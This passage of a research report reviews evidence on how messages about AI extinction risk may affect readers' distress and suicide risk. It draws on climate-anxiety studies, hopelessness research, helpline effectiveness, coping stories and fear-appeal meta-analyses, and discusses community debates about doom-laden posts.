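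That reply is somewhat weaker because AI safety careers are often insecure too. Many people enter through fellowships that last a few months and then have to apply for another one. Among 647 alumni of nine fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done a further fellowship at some point.

These numbers can't settle the dispute. The survey of 80 covers animal welfare as well as AI, people with problems may have been more willing to answer it, and its questions don't match those put to academics. Ticking "anxiety or worry" is also much easier than meeting a clinical threshold, so the gap between 54% and 17% means very little. Still, the comparison shows why high distress among people who study AI risk isn't enough to conclude that the subject made them ill. The fear of death is the most likely exception, since long hours and job insecurity don't obviously cause it.

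People in the field also know more than the audience for a viral post, have colleagues who share their concerns, and can spend the day doing something about the danger. A teenager alone with a phone has none of these advantages and could be worse off even if the professionals are coping.

### Climate anxiety as the nearest analogue

Researchers have had more time to study how young people respond to messages about climate change than to messages about AI catastrophe. The best-known study, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries: Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the US. The invitations did not mention the topic, so people with strong feelings about the climate had no special reason to take part.

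Of these young people, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it hurt their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening, 51% felt helpless, and 39% said climate change made them feel depressed. 55.7% said it made them think humanity is doomed.

Those figures have shaped much of the discussion of climate anxiety, but it is easy to read too much into them. Most questions allowed only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", which tends to inflate agreement and can't separate a passing thought from a fixed belief. Hickman and colleagues had no standard scale for climate anxiety and did not measure mental health, so they could not say whether the feelings had made anyone ill. Because they surveyed each person only once, they also could not show whether climate anxiety disrupts people's lives or whether people whose lives are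 already difficult worry more about the climate.

Worry was only weakly correlated with impairment, and many very worried young people were evidently still able to go about their lives. The correlation was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, so differences in worry account for about 5% of the differences in impairment. Negative thoughts, such as the belief that humanity is doomed, had a slightly stronger correlation with impairment, at 0.32, and account for about 10%.

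The survey also can't separate the effects of what young people had read from the effects of what they had lived through. Worry and impairment tended to be higher in poorer countries that climate change had hit more directly. In the Philippines, which suffers typhoons and coastal flooding, 73% thought humanity was doomed, compared with 46% in the US. AI has not yet caused comparable disasters, so fear of extinction from AI must come largely from what people read, watch and hear. Writers about AI therefore have more influence over that fear than climate writers have over fear of climate change.

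In *Climate change distress and impairment in Germany*, more than 49% of participants said news about climate change made them feel depressed, which is about as close as research on climate distress gets to a question about content. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* cites a survey by the Royal College of Psychiatrists in which 57% of child and adolescent psychiatrists had seen young patients distressed about the environment.

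On the other hand, *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* followed young people for a year and found that their average distress hardly changed, from 18.8 to 18.2 on its scale. "Hopeless", "scared" and "depressed" were the emotions they reported least, well behind "concerned". If a steady supply of bad news wore most young people down, the average should have risen, though a few people could have become much more distressed without raising it noticeably.

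*Hope and Fear* cites research in California in which young people who felt nervous, depressed or stressed about climate change had higher rates of suicidal ideation. This is the most relevant finding in the climate literature, but it is hard to interpret because a depressed teenager is likely to feel depressed about the climate along with everything else. A Dutch survey of 1,006 young adults, reported in *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change*, supports that reading. Respondents were less anxious about the climate than they were in general, and the two kinds of anxiety had a correlation of 0.39. Climate distress may be partly a symptom of a wider problem, and the same could be true of distress about AI.

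### How strongly hopelessness predicts suicide

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck made hopelessness central to suicide research. As *A unidimensional short form of the Beck Hopelessness Scale (BHS-7)* explains the theory, a hopeless person expects the worst for themselves and believes their problems have no solution, so suicide can start to look like a way of dealing with them.

Long-term studies link hopelessness to later suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though less strongly than the theory might suggest. In a meta-analysis of 166 publications on depression, hopelessness and later suicidal thoughts or behaviour, hopelessness was associated with about twice the odds of suicidal ideation (odds ratio 2.19, 95% confidence interval 1.60 to 3.00), attempts (1.95, 1.59 to 2.39) and death by suicide (1.98, 1.46 to 2.69). The link with attempts was equally strong in adolescents and adults. The ideation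 samples were all adults, so the analysis could not test that link in young people.

*A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* found a steeper drop in the strength of association from suicidal thoughts to deaths. The factors that hopelessness theories emphasise were associated with 3.38 times the odds of ideation, 1.55 times the odds of an attempt and 1.34 times the odds of death, though the last figure was compatible with no link. Studies with small or null results seemed to be missing, and a statistical correction for this cut the odds ratio for all outcomes combined from 1.83 to 1.05, which is close to no association. Such corrections work badly when studies disagree this much, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

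The link between hopelessness and suicidal ideation may also partly reflect other kinds of suffering. *Clinical predictors of suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide death*, which covers people with depressive disorders, describes research in which the link weakened after researchers controlled for symptoms of depression and anxiety. In a two-year study of high-risk students cited in *Psychological pain and suicidal behavior*, hopelessness no longer predicted ideation after researchers controlled for psychological pain.

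A further limitation is that most of these studies measured hopelessness once, as if it were a fixed trait, and then followed people for years. They show that hopeless people are at higher risk, but not that making someone more hopeless raises their risk, which the case for safe messaging about AI catastrophe requires. The most useful exception is a study of 611 students, also cited in *Psychological pain and suicidal behavior*, in which changes in hopelessness over four months predicted changes in suicidal ideation, though something else could have driven both.

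It is also unclear whether believing "humanity is doomed" counts as hopelessness in Beck's sense, which concerns a person's own life. Someone can expect civilisation to collapse and still look forward to the weekend, and if more than half of young people in ten countries think humanity is doomed, most of them must be doing something similar. The two kinds of hopelessness may merge in people who are already depressed, because hearing that nobody has a future confirms what they believed about their own. *Clinical predictors* mentions recent findings that hopelessness could strengthen the link between psychiatric symptoms and suicidal ideation. This would fit with that explanation, but nobody has tested it with messages about AI.

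As a rough calculation, suppose again that 10 million people read a post, and that it leaves one in a hundred (100,000 people) hopeless about their own lives for a year. That proportion is invented and may be far too high. At the ordinary US rate, about 13 of those 100,000 would die by suicide that year. If hopelessness itself doubles the risk, the post leads to about 13 more deaths. If it multiplies the risk by only 1.05, the corrected figure, the post leads to fewer than one more death. Vulnerable readers start from a higher risk, which would raise both numbers.

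The same assumptions give a much larger figure for suicidal ideation. At the 4% rate among US adults, 4,000 of the 100,000 would have seriously considered suicide that year anyway, and an odds ratio of 2.19 would raise that to roughly 8,400. Most of the harm, if there is any, would be suicidal thoughts that don't appear in death statistics, so researchers would have to ask readers about them directly.

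## Pointing audiences to support

Adding a helpline is the easiest change a writer can make for people whom AI catastrophe content leaves hopeless or suicidal, since it takes one line and doesn't change the argument. But it only works if a person in distress notices the line, recognises that it applies to them, makes contact, and gets some help from doing so, and people drop out at every step.

### Where people drop out

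Media coverage of suicide often doesn't direct people to support. *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers* found that only 1.4% of suicide reports from 2014 to 2017 told readers accurately where to get help. On social media, by contrast, most people have seen such information. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people, mostly aged 16 to 24, for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, and 78% had seen a message pointing them to help. They may not have read it, though. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites eye-tracking research suggesting that people skip anything that looks like a banner.

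People who do read a support notice may decide it is meant for someone else. In a survey by Marchant and colleagues, about half of respondents thought the sources of help were not relevant to them, although 95% of the sample had a history of self-harm.

About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website, and 70% of them score as severe. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Asked why they were reluctant to make contact, people with severe scores most often said their problems weren't serious enough. If people with severe suicidal thoughts believe this, someone who can't sleep after watching a video about extinction probably will too.

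Van der Burgt and colleagues then tried to change people's minds by giving half of the participants a message that answered their particular reason for holding back. The other half got general advice. The tailored message made no clear difference, as 33.1% of those who received it used a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. Both figures are still far above 10%. At the end of the trial, however, participants had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline", which may have influenced them more than what they had just read. People who volunteer for a study may also be unusually willing to seek help, and more than a third of them dropped out. But even if all the dropouts are counted as not using the link, 22% of everyone who started the trial used it.

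Prompting people at the right moment doesn't guarantee that they make contact either. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Whenever someone reported some intent to act on those thoughts, an app offered crisis services and tried to answer their doubts about using them. The app sent 221 of these messages to 36 people, who usually opened them and responded, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. They mostly said that using one wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things themselves, or that it would take too much time or effort. Many of them may not have been in crisis, because the app's threshold for sending a message was low. An earlier trial of a similar tool found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services.

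Onie and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how many people who see a helpline notice go on to call. They ran an advertisement for the US suicide hotline in searches for suicide-related terms. It was shown 16,505 times and led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or about six calls per thousand views. At that rate, if 100,000 people with suicidal thoughts read a viral post about AI, a helpline under it would lead to about 600 calls. That estimate is probably too high, because people who search for suicide-related terms already have the subject in mind, and a reader of a post about AI may not.

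Some audience members who call 988 would hang up before reaching anyone. In Nevada, callers abandoned 10% to 12% of 988 calls in 2025, according to *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*.

People who get through to a crisis line tend to feel better afterwards. All nine studies of telephone crisis lines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found less suicidal distress after the call. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since people tend to call when they feel worst, and *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found very few randomised trials that could rule this out. It also describes a study in which 41.9% of 654 US callers followed through after counsellors referred them to further care. Those already in treatment were about three times as likely to do so as those who weren't.

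### Logic's song

The best evidence that publicising a helpline can change behaviour comes from "1-800-273-8255", a hit song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017. The title was then the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). The song is about someone who calls the Lifeline in despair, and in the video his life starts to improve with the call.

*Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) used daily figures going back to 2010 to estimate how many Lifeline calls and suicides the United States would have had without the song. The estimates allowed for trends, seasons, several celebrity deaths and a television series about suicide. The study compared these estimates with the actual numbers on the 34 days when the song got the most attention on Twitter. Three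 of those days followed its release, 28 followed Logic's performance at the MTV Video Music Awards, and three his performance at the Grammys.

Over the 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (0.8% to 10.1%).

The evidence that calls rose is fairly convincing. They rose after each of the three events, and most after the MTV performance, which people discussed for longest. The evidence that suicides fell is weaker. The fall was statistically significant only for the three events combined, and not when the researchers added two smaller bursts of attention. However, they had planned in advance to combine the three main events, so they did not choose that combination because it gave a good result.

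The rise in calls also doesn't easily explain the fall in suicides. The figures work out to one fewer death for every 40 extra calls. People who call a crisis line are at high risk, but surely fewer than one in 40 would otherwise have died within a few weeks. If the fall is real, much of it probably had other causes, perhaps that listeners turned to friends and family or took heart from the story.

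The song is therefore weak evidence for putting a line of text under a video. Logic's listeners got the number as part of a story, heard repeatedly, about someone who used it and recovered. (The next section covers stories of coping.) The song had more than a billion Spotify streams by the end of 2020, yet the two smaller bursts of attention had no clear effect on calls. The song also encourages people to call, while a video about extinction may persuade viewers that they have no future and then show them a phone number for a few seconds.

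### Notices in search results, on platforms and in the news

Search engines show a helpline number when people search for certain suicide-related terms, which is similar to putting one under a video. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied searches in the US, the UK, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At the time, Google showed these notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the US and the UK. The notices had no detectable effect on whether people made more suicide-related searches. Among people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% searched again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

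Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. Search records don't include phone calls, however, so the study could have missed the main benefit. Onie and colleagues cite reports that the notices have sometimes raised calls to the US hotline by 10%.

Notices may work better before a crisis than during one. When Onie and colleagues ran a second campaign, in Australia, people who searched for things like loneliness or debt clicked on the advertisement 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts.

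*Online help for people with suicidal thoughts* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 53 British adults who had gone online while suicidal. Most of them ignored or avoided help pages when they felt worst, and some thought the pop-ups were patronising. They were more open to help earlier on, or once the crisis had passed. Signposting was one of their main complaints, because many had already tried the services on offer and seeing them again made it seem that nothing could help. They wanted live chat, self-help tools and accounts by people who had been through the same thing, all on the page they were already reading.

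About a third of the people Marchant and colleagues surveyed had contacted a professional source of help that a platform suggested. Four in five said they would be more likely to seek or accept help by text or message than through a helpline, and more than half wanted local help. One British interviewee said that the phone numbers on TikTok were usually American.

Users seem to want support information. Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2025), in *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, surveyed 3,549 people and found that helpline details were among the safety features they supported most. But support pages need maintenance. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* found broken links and spelling mistakes in some of the mental health pages on Instagram and TikTok.

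The evidence from news stories is more limited. Hawley and colleagues found that suicides in Toronto declined after articles that offered help or hope, but they counted a helpline as only one of several hopeful elements, so the effect of helplines alone is unknown. The 2026 meta-analysis couldn't establish whether reporting guidelines lead newspapers to include helplines more often.

None of these studies compared the same article with and without a helpline. Such a trial would be cheap and more useful to someone writing about AI than any of the research above.

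### What support fits dread about AI

A crisis line is the right support for someone who may be in immediate danger. The counsellor doesn't need an opinion about AI to help a caller get through the next few hours. A single call is unlikely to be enough for someone who has slept badly for a month and keeps reading about extinction, and they may not think a notice that mentions only suicide is meant for them.

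Therapy is a better fit for fear that lasts for weeks and disrupts work, sleep or relationships, provided the therapist understands the fear. In *Has anyone here had therapy to help handle thoughts of AI doom?*, Whestler describes going to two sessions and getting "nothing but blank looks". Whestler was having a particularly bad time, found it hard to talk to strangers about emotions, and had put a lot of energy into booking.

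The therapist's blank looks may have had little to do with AI. Whestler said this therapist was hard to talk to in general, and had passed over others because they had no openings. One person replied that a therapist could teach more productive habits of thought without being an expert on AI. That seems right, since therapists treat people who fear death without being able to promise them that they won't die. More therapists are also hearing about fear of AI from clients, at least in Silicon Valley, where Candice Thompson now hears about it regularly.

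Other people suggested finding a therapist or coach from within the AI risk community, so that Whestler wouldn't have to explain the danger first and perhaps frighten the therapist. But this might make it harder to question a belief that the therapist shares.

Mind notes that some people feel lonely because nobody around them shares their view of AI, and suggests peer support groups for people with similar experiences. Peer support can also hold back recovery. Marchant and colleagues interviewed someone who had kept a social media account about recovering from self-harm. It made them feel less alone, but it also kept mental illness at the centre of their identity and made them competitive about getting worse. A group that meets to talk about extinction could plausibly affect its members in the same way.

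Self-help material is free, private and available at any hour. The charity Mind suggests that people try to accept some uncertainty about AI, do something calming, and take manageable action if they feel able to. Its advice is for worries about AI in general and doesn't mention extinction, so someone who thinks they will be dead in ten years may find it irrelevant.

Chatbots are always available too, but Mind warns that they may not detect when someone is in crisis, and that people with obsessive compulsive disorder can become dependent on their reassurance. Asking a chatbot every night whether AI will kill everyone seems like an easy way to develop that dependence.

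### The LessWrong compilation

People who worry about AI extinction began compiling their own list of support several years before the warnings of 2026. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger, published a post that treated humanity's chances as close to hopeless and proposed "death with dignity" as a goal. The post started a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people had debated AI risk for years. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected the responses that might help people cope, and they expanded the list a year later.

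The 2023 version includes essays on living with the fear and practices such as meditation and deliberate grieving. It also lists eight therapists and twelve coaches, many with prices. Most came from an existing directory for effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to do the most good it can), and Scammell and DivineMango checked that they were familiar with AI risk. They also warned that conversations about AI risk can worsen existing mental health conditions, and told anyone in crisis to consult a professional, though they gave no crisis line number.

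The essays disagree, which is probably a strength, because people cope in different ways. One compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and the 14% chance of dying of cancer, and argues that people routinely make plans despite such risks. This may calm someone who thinks the odds are about 2%, but it offers much less to someone who thinks they are 70%.

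Other entries could do harm. The compilation links to writing about "heroic responsibility", the idea that people should treat the fate of the world as their own job. One commenter said that trying to live this way, which included worrying that even talking about AI might speed it up, led them to see themselves as evil. They thought the idea didn't belong in a list about good mental health. This is one person's experience, but it shows why someone with clinical training should review such a list before a popular channel links to it.

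The compilation's main advantage over a helpline number is that readers can tell it is for them. It deals with the fear they have, and they don't have to be suicidal to use it. But it is written for insiders, and somebody has to keep it up to date. When the 2023 version came out, one of the therapists it listed was fully booked and one of the coaches was on indefinite leave.

It is unclear how many AI risk organisations, films and channels link to any kind of support. Someone could check the pages of the most popular ones in an afternoon, and it would be worth doing.

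### Is a helpline number a token?

Critics could say that a helpline mostly benefits the person who adds it, who can feel responsible without changing anything else. A phone number under a video is a poor substitute for helping users make a plan for staying safe and checking on them one to three days later, as the Jed Foundation wants chatbots to do.

The critics are right that a helpline number does little by itself, but that justifies omitting it only if including it makes writers less likely to fix the rest of their content. Evidence from Toronto suggests it doesn't, because newspapers there began to list sources of help more often and mention suicide methods less often over the same period. However, researchers were pressing those newspapers to improve, and people who make YouTube videos may not face similar pressure.

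A helpline is also worth including even if it helps only a little. Onie and colleagues paid about $14 in advertising for each call to the hotline, while listing a number under a video is free. The listing may annoy people who have already tried the number and weren't helped, though including a text service and support for people who are frightened but not suicidal should reduce that.

The criticism is strongest when a helpline number appears under a video that says everyone will die and nothing can be done. A viewer who believes that has little reason to call, and the only remedy is to change the video's message.

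## Avoiding hopelessness cues and giving people something to do

A speaker can give terrible odds without saying that action is useless. "Nothing you do matters" is a claim about whether action changes the odds, and it doesn't follow from an estimate such as "I think doom is 90% likely." Someone could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and believe that an international treaty would cut it to 60%. People can also be helpless against a very unlikely danger. Nobody could do anything about a lethal burst of radiation from a nearby star, even if the chance of one were only one in a million.

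A hopelessness cue is wording or imagery that presents a bad outcome as certain and action as useless, such as "It's over, and nobody can stop it." A 90% estimate of a bad outcome isn't a hopelessness cue, though some people will round it up to certainty. It helps to say outright that the estimate leaves a one in ten chance of avoiding that outcome, and that it is one person's judgement.

*CERC* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, distinguishes hopelessness from helplessness in its psychology chapter. Hopelessness is the feeling that nobody can make the situation better, and helplessness is the feeling that you can't improve your own situation or protect yourself. Most people who hear about the risk of extinction from AI are close to helpless in this sense, but it is much less clear that the situation is hopeless.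 A writer who conflates the two tells readers that nobody can fix the problem, rather than that they can't fix it alone.

### Stories of coping with a suicidal crisis

The best-tested alternative to a hopeless message is a story about someone who was suicidal and got through it. Researchers call the benefit of such stories the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until three boys remind him that he has other options.

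*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants. The stories ranged from 30-second videos to a three-hour documentary, and many were newspaper articles of about 500 words. The comparison groups read or watched something unrelated, such as an article about residents annoyed by a building project.

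The main analysis covered the 569 participants who were already somewhat vulnerable, from the six trials in which people told their own stories. Those who saw a story had less suicidal ideation afterwards than the comparison group, by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). This is a small effect. The average person in the story group had less suicidal ideation than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect.

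Among all 1,138 participants in those trials, the difference was only 0.06 and could easily be due to chance. Vulnerable participants made up half of that total, so the other half probably gained little or nothing. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues originally planned to report results by level of vulnerability, but after registering the study they decided to make the vulnerable group their main analysis. This is reasonable for suicide prevention, but it means the headline result comes from the group in which the stories worked.

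In most of the trials, "vulnerable" people were those who scored in the upper half of an ordinary sample on a questionnaire, so the result provides little evidence about people in a crisis. Five of the eight trials measured suicidal ideation indirectly, by asking people how important they found various reasons for staying alive. All eight took place in Austria or Australia, none followed people for more than four weeks, and members of the team that pooled the trials had run every one of them.

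The stories had no clear effect on people's willingness to seek help (0.14, interval −0.15 to 0.43). One trial did find an increase. It used *Man Up*, a documentary that encouraged Australian men to talk about their problems. But *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* lists this trial among the five that showed no significant effect on suicidal ideation. A story that makes people more willing to seek help may not reduce their suicidal thoughts.

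People who are seriously ill may react differently. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 172 patients in Vienna, nearly all of them in hospital, received one of two articles. One was an interview with someone who called a crisis line and recovered, and the other was about a campaign to rebuild a railway. Both included a short notice about the crisis line, so the trial tested whether the interview had an effect beyond that of the notice.

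A week later, the 99 patients with depression or another mood disorder had slightly less suicidal ideation than similar patients who had read about the railway (an effect of 0.15). Immediately after reading, the 73 patients with other diagnoses had slightly more (0.19). This increase may be a fluke, because the groups were small and the paper in one place describes it as just short of statistical significance. The story also lowered patients' mood and made them more willing to call a crisis line, but neither effect lasted the week. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues measured hopelessness but don't describe a significant effect on it. This matters for AI catastrophe content because the case for changing it is based largely on hopelessness.

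In *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect*, Arendt, Till and colleagues (2025) showed 180 adults ten Instagram posts by an invented influencer who had survived a suicide attempt. Another 174 saw posts about Austrian boy scouts. The first group's average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 2.03 to 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the scouting group's barely changed. The first group's willingness to seek help also rose, from 5.07 to 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 7, although none of the posts explicitly told people to seek it.

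These effects are much larger than those in the earlier trials, which is a reason to doubt them. Participants rated their reasons for staying alive, read posts telling them they were worth being here tomorrow, and then immediately rated the same reasons again. Some may well have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Many came through one researcher's personal network, and only 354 of the 1,025 people who opened the first page finished the study. Short posts can probably help, but are unlikely to help this much for long.

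### A coping story when the threat hasn't passed

The crisis ends in all of these stories. Suicidal crises usually do end, so the stories are honest as well as comforting. A writer can't end a story about AI with the danger over, and "I used to worry about AI, but then I realised it would be fine" would mislead readers if the writer doesn't believe it.

An honest story would have to be about the person's despair. For example, someone stops sleeping after reading about extinction, sees a doctor, tells a friend, and cuts down on what they read. A few months later they are back at work and enjoying things, though they still think the danger is real. People with incurable illnesses often tell stories like this. The stories in the trials may be similar, since someone can survive a suicidal crisis without solving the problem that led to it.

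No trial has tested such a story. Describing the person's terror in detail might frighten people who had never thought about extinction, and the brief drop in the Vienna patients' mood suggests that even a hopeful story can upset people for a while. If the person recovers by becoming an AI safety researcher, readers may conclude that recovery depends on getting a job that hardly anyone can get. A nurse or a student who recovers with ordinary help would be a better main character.

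### What crisis communicators do

A coping story helps with despair but gives people nothing to do about the danger itself. Crisis communicators have had to deal with that problem for much longer. CDC's *CERC* (2018), the introduction to the same manual, has six principles:

1. Be first, because people tend to stick with the first source they hear from.
2. Be right, which includes saying what officials don't know and how they are finding out.
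3. Be credible, which means staying honest during the crisis.
4. Express empathy by acknowledging what people are feeling.
5. Promote action, because meaningful things to do calm anxiety and give people some sense of control.
6. Show respect, particularly when people feel vulnerable.

The CDC tells officials to acknowledge fear rather than try to eliminate it, to avoid reassuring people too much, and never to promise an outcome they can't guarantee. It warns that hiding bad news makes people confused, angry and uncooperative, and says that people seldom panic the way films suggest. An honest warning about AI could follow all of these rules and still be very frightening.

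The fifth principle is the most relevant and the hardest to apply. CDC was thinking of officials who can tell people to boil their water or leave town, though it also allows for actions that don't directly protect anyone, such as donating blood, agreeing on a family check-in plan or putting up a flag. To support the claim that action calms people, it cites a review of how people recover from trauma, which is only indirect evidence because it didn't test what to say about a future danger.

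The manual gives an example of people frightened by a danger they can't act on. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, people on the west coast of North America worried about radiation crossing the Pacific, and some thought they should take potassium iodide, as officials had advised people near the danger to do. Taking the pills unnecessarily risks dangerous side effects. Communicators gave these people other things to do: help people in Japan, look up the radiation levels reaching the United States, and tell friends that the pills could be harmful.

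Someone who watches a video about AI extinction may feel an urge to do something drastic, such as leaving university or spending their savings. Suggesting something sensible to do instead is more useful than telling them not to act on the urge. They could write to a representative, learn how governments test AI models, or talk to someone about the video.

CDC also wants people's alarm to be in proportion to the hazard. Officials can judge this for a chemical leak by measuring the concentration in the air. Nobody can measure the hazard from AI this way, and experts' estimates differ enormously, so writers can't know what level of alarm is proportionate. But they can avoid making the danger sound worse than they think it is.

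### Whether fear needs a remedy to work

Research on fear appeals suggests that adding advice strengthens a warning, although campaigners might worry that it would weaken the warning by making the danger seem manageable. A fear appeal is a message that emphasises the harm people will suffer unless they do what it recommends, such as quitting smoking.

The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. People first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and if it isn't, they ignore the message. If it is, they ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). They deal with the danger if both answers are yes, and otherwise they deal with their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination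 Intentions* explains that dealing with fear can mean avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat. The model therefore predicts that people who watch a frightening video that tells them nothing will help will mostly learn to stop watching.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They worked better when they included efficacy information, meaning what people can do about a threat and evidence that it helps. But fear appeals without this information did not backfire, although a strict reading of the model predicts that they would. Very frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

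*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined which kind of efficacy information affects how well fear appeals work, using 158 comparisons between a fear appeal and a milder message or no message. Each row below gives the average effect on intentions and behaviour.

| What the fear appeal says | Comparisons | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
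| The action works | 81 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| The action may not, or will not, work | 17 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| Nothing about whether you can | 104 | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could do it made no difference. The second finding is less certain, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of information separately. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which interventions that raised people's belief in both had a very large effect (0.98), compared with 0.38 for those that raised only the belief that the action works. Telling people that they can do something may not be enough to make them believe it.

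This means that people who see AI catastrophe content need both a link to a letter-writing page and a reason to think that letters do some good. A doctor recommending a vaccine can cite trials, but someone recommending a letter about AI has much less evidence to offer. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better when they ask people to do something once, so one letter is a better request than a lifelong commitment.

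Even then, campaigners may see only a small effect. Eleven comparisons in the 2022 analysis concerned the environment or society, the topics closest to AI, and their average effect was just 0.06. People may respond less when a danger threatens everyone and no individual can remove it.

There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they intend to do. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, as the model predicts. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles. Only one measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

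None of this research shows whether efficacy information protects a vulnerable audience. When Tannenbaum and colleagues say that fear appeals don't backfire, they mean that the messages didn't make people less likely to follow the advice. A message could leave a few people unable to sleep and still count as a success in these studies if it persuaded most of its audience. It is plausible that efficacy information also reduces distress, and CDC relies on this argument, but someone would have to test it by measuring hopelessness after people watch the same AI video with and without that information.

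### The request on the Effective Altruism Forum

People in the AI risk community have argued about much of this without drawing on the research. In 2023, a user called tcelferact asked authors on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement of the same name, to stop making posts about AI risk more distressing than necessary. The user wrote that titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were extremely hard on them emotionally and made them use the forum less. They suspected that some people were unconsciously spreading their own anxiety to relieve it, and had noticed the same thing in reporting on climate change.

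tcelferact suggested that authors ask what action they want readers to take as a result of the information, and make sure they have a good answer. As an example that met this test, tcelferact cited another Yudkowsky post, a piece for *Time* that tcelferact found harrowing but that clearly asked readers to support certain political measures. tcelferact did not want anyone to censor a realistic assessment, and accepted that some people would find the subject too much.

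This test fits the distinction between a high estimate and a hopelessness cue, because it allows any probability of doom as long as the author says what follows from it. It may be too strict as a general rule. A forecast can be worth publishing before anyone knows what to do about it, and authors can always add a token action to pass the test. The theory about people spreading their anxiety is a guess about other people's motives, and the request doesn't depend on it.

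The first commenter objected that what people on the forum believe matters more than how they feel. Ideally the two wouldn't conflict, the commenter wrote, but truth should come first when they do. Another user agreed. This objection slightly misses the point, since tcelferact had asked for more information in pessimistic posts, not less. It applies better to writers who might soften an estimate out of kindness.

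Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued that despair and resignation make people wait passively for disaster, whereas anger and moral outrage make them rally others. He acknowledged that outrage can also divide people into camps, cloud their judgement and motivate violence, but thought effective altruists are too neutral. He wrote that if they forbid themselves anger, they have little left but despair. tcelferact did not object to outrage from people who also say what they are doing and what they want readers to do, but was sceptical of posts that contain only outrage.

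Miller is probably right that anger is less paralysing than despair. But the downsides he lists are serious for a message that reaches millions of strangers, some of whom are already desperate, and a depressed reader may turn the anger on themselves. Determination seems a safer aim. Another commenter said they had aimed for that mood in a post with a long list of possible actions, and tcelferact replied that the post more than met the request.

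Someone else proposed tags that would let overwhelmed users hide pessimistic posts, or perhaps only those that gave readers nothing to act on. tcelferact worried that people who filtered out only the bad news would miss something important, and preferred to ask authors to take more care.

### Reactions to "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's 2022 LessWrong post is a harder case because it combines a hopelessness cue with a reason to act. Yudkowsky sees almost no hope for humanity's survival but proposes that people still work to improve the odds, and he measures "dignity" by the logarithm of those odds. Doubling the odds therefore earns the same credit wherever they start, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2% counts for as much as raising it from 33% to 50%.

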